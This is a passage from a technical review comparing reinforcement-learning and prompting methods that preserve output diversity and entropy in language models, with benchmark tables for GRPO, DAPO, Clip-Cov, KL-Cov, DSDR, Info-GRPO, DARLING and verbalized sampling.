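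The change requires no extra computation, and several teams have adopted it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that it helps retain entropy, and *Part I* (2025) found that it reduces the fall in entropy in models that had already had alignment training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit has the opposite effect to the upper one.

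The effect on accuracy is less consistent. Two teams compared the full DAPO system with GRPO on seven models in total. DAPO scored higher on five, and the differences ranged from −2.5 to +2.4 points. DAPO also changes other parts of training, such as skipping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the clipping bound.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

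Cui and colleagues target the few tokens that lower entropy most. They identify them with the token score described earlier, which is high when a likely token has a high advantage. Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalizes shifts away from their probability at sampling time. It applies to the top 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one. In a batch of 2,048 answers of 1,000 tokens each, 0.02% is about 410 tokens.

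The researchers argue that a higher clipping bound works similarly but less precisely. It allows more of the rare tokens that have positive advantages into the update, and these tokens have an average score of about −0.03. In their runs, the higher bound raised entropy early on but later became unstable.

The table shows their results on Qwen2.5 models, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The published averages do not match the plain means of the seven published scores, so the table gives both.

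| Training | 7B, published | 7B, recomputed | 32B, published | 32B, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Higher clipping bound | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

*Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the widely used training library verl, repeats the published averages. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both beat the higher bound on either average, but their order on the smaller model depends on the average used. The gain is larger on the 32-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%. The higher bound reached 35.6% on that test but lost seven points on MATH-500.

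Other groups have had mixed results. When Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the official code, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both scored 39.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The comparison was uneven because GRPO used twice the learning rate and 16 answers per prompt instead of 8. In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, KL-Cov beat ordinary training on both models and both tasks, though by only 0.3 points in one case.

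### Entropy in the advantage

Entropy can also change how much each token learns from a reward. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an entropy term to each token's advantage. In their published code, with the settings for GRPO, the new advantage is

A + min(0.4H, |A|/2)

In a group of eight answers with two correct, the advantages are +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, these become +2.13 and −0.29. Where entropy is 0.02 nats, they hardly change. Training therefore reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in correct answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones. It treats H as a constant here, so the term does not directly push the model towards the uniform distribution.

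The researchers compared this method with an ordinary entropy bonus on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks, and the last column uses 16 to 256 samples per problem. All the trained models used the higher clipping bound.

| Training | One answer | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 74.0 |
| GRPO | 33.4 | 63.4 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 34.3 | 65.2 |
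| GRPO with entropy in the advantage | 35.2 | 68.9 |

The advantage method did better than the bonus on both measures, although the untrained model still solved the most problems over many samples. The advantage method also solved more problems over many samples than GRPO, even though its token-level entropy was half as high by step 2,000 (0.17 nats, compared with 0.34). With the ordinary bonus, entropy rose suddenly after step 1,500.

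The baseline looks weak, because Cheng and colleagues measured GRPO at 55.3% on MATH500 and the untrained model at 54.4%, while Hu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 75.5%. Some of the method's gain could come from fixing unfinished answers or formatting. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO reached 83.0% on MATH500, the method added 1.8 points when the model gave one answer and 1.4 when it drew many samples.

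### Counting final answers

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so a developer can compare them and reward the ones that differ. The simplest comparison uses only the final answer. Song and colleagues found that untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per mathematics question on average, even over many samples, which is few enough for a program to count.

Over a long run, GRPO solved fewer of its own training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. It also produced fewer distinct answers to the questions it had not yet solved, although a question with no correct sampled answers provides no gradient. This loss of variety must have spread from the solved questions through the shared weights.

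Their method adds a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has already given the same final answer to the same question during training. This adapts a classic rule for favoring rarely tried options. The bonus alone improved results on the training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. The researchers suspect that it made the model revisit wrong answers too often.

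A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is +0.5 for a new answer, zero for an answer's fourth appearance, and -0.4 for its hundredth. The method turns off the bonus when every answer in the group is correct, since it would otherwise penalize the model for correct answers. The update also skips the final answer's tokens, so the model can't get the bonus by attaching different numbers to the same reasoning.

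A second method penalizes repeated answers within the current group rather than across all of training. It is meant to keep the finished model's outputs varied, while the historical count is meant to help find correct answers during training. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B three times per setting and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. Both methods beat GRPO at nearly every number of samples from 1 to 32.

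Counting final answers helps a model find the right one but doesn't reward reaching it by a second method. It also requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays.

### Distance between correct solutions

DSDR, the method of Wan and colleagues, rewards differences only among correct answers. It averages two measures of difference. The first is the average distance between an answer's embedding and those of the other answers in the group. The second is the share of the answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 plus at most a small multiple of this average, and a wrong answer still gets 0. The method also requires a small embedding model and one matrix multiplication per group.

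The multiple is only 0.001, so the score has a negligible effect when some answers are right and others wrong. When all eight are right, GRPO magnifies that effect by dividing by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 0.2 and one scores 0.4, the rewards differ by only 0.0002, but the advantages become −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for seven wrong answers and one correct one. This assumes that the small constant GRPO adds to the standard deviation is much smaller than 0.0002. The model would otherwise have learned nothing from this group, but the score now pushes it strongly towards the unusual solution and away from the common one, even if the common one is better.

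DSDR also adds an entropy bonus for correct answers only, which is stronger for more distinctive ones. The table shows the percentage of 16 sampled answers that were correct, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.0 | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| DAPO | 22.5 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR without the reward for difference | | 31.4 | 43.8 |
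| DSDR without the entropy bonus | | 34.9 | 41.2 |
| DSDR | 25.6 | 36.8 | 46.8 |

Removing the reward for difference hurts Qwen3-1.7B more than removing the entropy bonus does, while the reverse is true for Qwen3-4B. Without the reward for difference, entropy quickly rose too high. About five of the seven points that DSDR gains over GRPO on the largest model come from the two small AIME sets. GRPO is also a weak baseline on MATH500, where it lowered that model's score from 65.8% to 63.8%.

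Wan and colleagues then sampled 32 answers per problem and had GPT-5.2 grade their variety from 1 to 10. DSDR scored higher than DAPO on all four benchmarks, and it also solved more problems within 32 attempts. On the AIME and Olympiad problems, its lead in problems solved grew with the number of samples, which suggests that DSDR did more than raise the probability of a single solution per problem.

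### Correlation-aware exploration

Info-GRPO, by Hu and colleagues, combines an entropy bonus with an entropy penalty. For eight of the 16 answers to each training prompt, the prompt ends with a line such as "Choosing random seed 7", where the seed ranges from 1 to 10. The loss penalizes entropy on these answers and rewards it, at half the strength, on the other eight. Each seed is meant to lead to its own confident line of reasoning, so that the variety is between whole solutions rather than between tokens. After training, the model receives the ordinary prompt with no seed.

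The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the seed says about the answer:

I(answer; seed) = H(answer) − H(answer, given the seed)

An exact version would weight the two terms equally. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, equal weighting made training unstable and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 52.5%, compared with 57.9% for GRPO and 62.1% with the bonus at half strength. A plain entropy bonus did about as badly in the same test.

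The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The entropy-control column uses the adjustable bonus from Skywork-OR1.

| Model | GRPO | Entropy control | Info-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.7 | | 61.6 |

On LiveCodeBench, Info-GRPO raised the accuracy of the DeepSeek-Qwen model from 38.1% to 40.1% for single answers and from 50.2% to 52.0% for eight attempts. The method takes no more samples than GRPO.

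It is less clear that the seeds caused the gain. Adding them to the prompts without the entropy terms lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%. But Hu and colleagues did not test a single fixed seed, and acknowledge that this leaves the seeds' contribution uncertain. The penalty is twice as strong as the bonus, so entropy fell faster than under GRPO, and part of the gain could be the effect of entropy minimization described in the previous section.

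More varied outputs were not always more accurate. On AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B, Info-GRPO produced the most varied solutions of six methods (an average embedding distance of 0.287, against 0.206 for GRPO), but its accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 10.8% for GRPO. Skywork's method was the second most varied and had the lowest accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that variety helps only when a model can already produce some sound solutions.

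### Rewarding quality and difference together

Stories and advice have no verifier, so a method for them needs a measure of quality as well as one of variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier on human judgments to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. Their method, DARLING, multiplies this by a quality score from a reward model:

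reward = quality × diversity

Multiplying the quality and diversity scores avoids having to balance their different scales, but it can greatly lower the reward for a good, common answer. Suppose that six of eight answers solve a problem by one method, one solves it by another and one is wrong. Before any rescaling, each of the six gets a reward of 0.29, the other correct answer gets 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. The common solution's reward is below the average of 0.34, so training slightly discourages it.

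The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges answers to general instructions, and the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which gives a model the same open-ended prompt several times. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward to improbable answers.

| Training | 8B, win rate | 8B, distinct answers | 70B, win rate | 70B, distinct answers |
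|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 3.53 | 69.5 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

DARLING had the best score in every column and also led on a creative-writing benchmark. The measure of variety somewhat favors DARLING, because its classifier learned from the same human judgments as NoveltyBench's. In one example, a user asked for one place to buy a leather wallet. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterward, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. It also gave several sentences of reasons each time, although the user had asked it to leave out its thought process.

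On competition mathematics, Li and colleagues report that DARLING outperformed GRPO both for single answers and over many samples. The main drawback is the computation needed for the classifier, which has to compare 28 pairs of answers per prompt when there are eight samples.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) measures the diversity of a whole group of answers as the volume their embeddings span. For two embeddings of length 1, the determinant of their similarity matrix, which increases with this volume, is 0.75 at a cosine similarity of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. Any exact duplicate reduces the volume to zero. In tests on instructions, summaries, stories and reasoning, the method increased semantic diversity without a substantial loss of quality.

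Developers can also change the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including DivPO, which favors rare answers among the good ones. In Li and colleagues' test on the smaller Llama model, DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, but its win rate was 43.5%, below ordinary GRPO's.

### Sampling temperature

Raising the temperature needs no training, but it affects every position alike, including those where only one token is right. As described earlier, the cross-entropy model of Dhanakshirur and colleagues scored about 11 points lower in two of three tests when sampled at a temperature of 0.8 than when decoded greedily.

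Temperature also can't easily bring back an option that training has nearly removed. Suppose reinforcement learning has cut a good alternative's probability from 0.3 to 0.0001 and put nearly all the rest on one token. Restoring a 0.3 to 0.7 split between the two would take a temperature of about 11, at which the 150,000 tail tokens would hold almost all the probability.

Li and colleagues sampled their models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and plotted quality against the number of distinct answers. DARLING gave a better combination of the two than GRPO at both model sizes, so raising the temperature of a GRPO model did not make its answers as varied as DARLING's at the same quality.

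### Asking for several answers at once

A tuned model's output distribution can be very narrow even at a temperature of 1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for a random digit produced 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), tuned models that collapse to one answer like this can still describe the correct distribution when asked for it in a single call.

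*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025. The user asks for several outputs, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. The model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its prefix, so it can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do when each joke is sampled separately.

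In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on questions with many valid answers, allowing up to 100 answers per question. The best prompt that simply asked for all the answers covered 92.4% of them with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Adding probabilities to the simple prompt gave 93.8% and 87.2%, which was slightly better for Llama but worse for GPT-4o.

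Prompting can also be combined with changes to the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some layers of a tuned model to their pretrained weights. In its tests on open-ended questions, verbalized sampling and layer restoration were complementary.

The method is awkward for long solutions because five 1,000-token solutions become one 5,000-token output. The studies of verbalized sampling described here did not test it on mathematics or code.

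### The methods side by side

Gains in the table are percentage points over ordinary GRPO for single answers unless otherwise noted in the cell. A dash means the studies compared here report no result.

| Method | What it varies | Extra cost | Main failure | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy bonus | Any next token | Almost none | Entropy explosion | About −1 to +1 | — | More varied but less coherent in one small model |
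| Selective entropy bonus | Likely next tokens | Almost none, but more settings | Can still explode without a target level | +0.7 to +2.9 | — | — |
| KL penalty | Tokens that are plausible under the reference model | A pass through the reference model | Preserves old mistakes | Lower accuracy | — | — |
| Higher clipping bound | Rare tokens in correct answers | None | Can become unstable late in training | −2.5 to +2.4 for the full DAPO system | — | — |
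| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Alternatives to a few confident tokens | Scoring the tokens in each batch | Gains do not always replicate | +1.8 to +6.4 in the developers' tests, −1.9 in a retest | — | — |
| Entropy in the advantage | Choices at uncertain positions | Almost none | Token entropy still falls | +1.8 | — | — |
| Counting final answers | Final answers | A counter per question | Ignores different routes to one answer | Better than GRPO at most sample sizes | — | Needs a countable answer |
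| DSDR | Correct solutions | A small embedding model | Can punish good, common solutions | +1.6 to +7.2 | — | — |
| Info-GRPO | Solutions under different seeds | No extra samples | Little gain on a weaker model | +0.2 to +4.0 | +2.0 | — |
| DARLING | Meanings of whole answers | A classifier for each pair of answers | Can punish good, common answers | Better than GRPO | — | Higher win rates and about twice as many distinct answers |
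| Temperature | Every next token | None | Nonsense at high settings | 11 points below greedy decoding at 0.8 | 11 points below greedy decoding at 0.8 | Worse trade-off than DARLING |
| Verbalized sampling | Items in a list | One longer output | Often no better than a plain list | — | — | Covers 78% to 89% of short answers |

The gains in different rows are not directly comparable, because the developers used different models, training data and benchmarks. The four methods that reward differences between whole answers (counting final answers, DSDR, Info-GRPO and DARLING) were never tested against each other or against the selective bonuses SIREN, AEnt and TRE. The tests described earlier did compare the selective bonuses with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.
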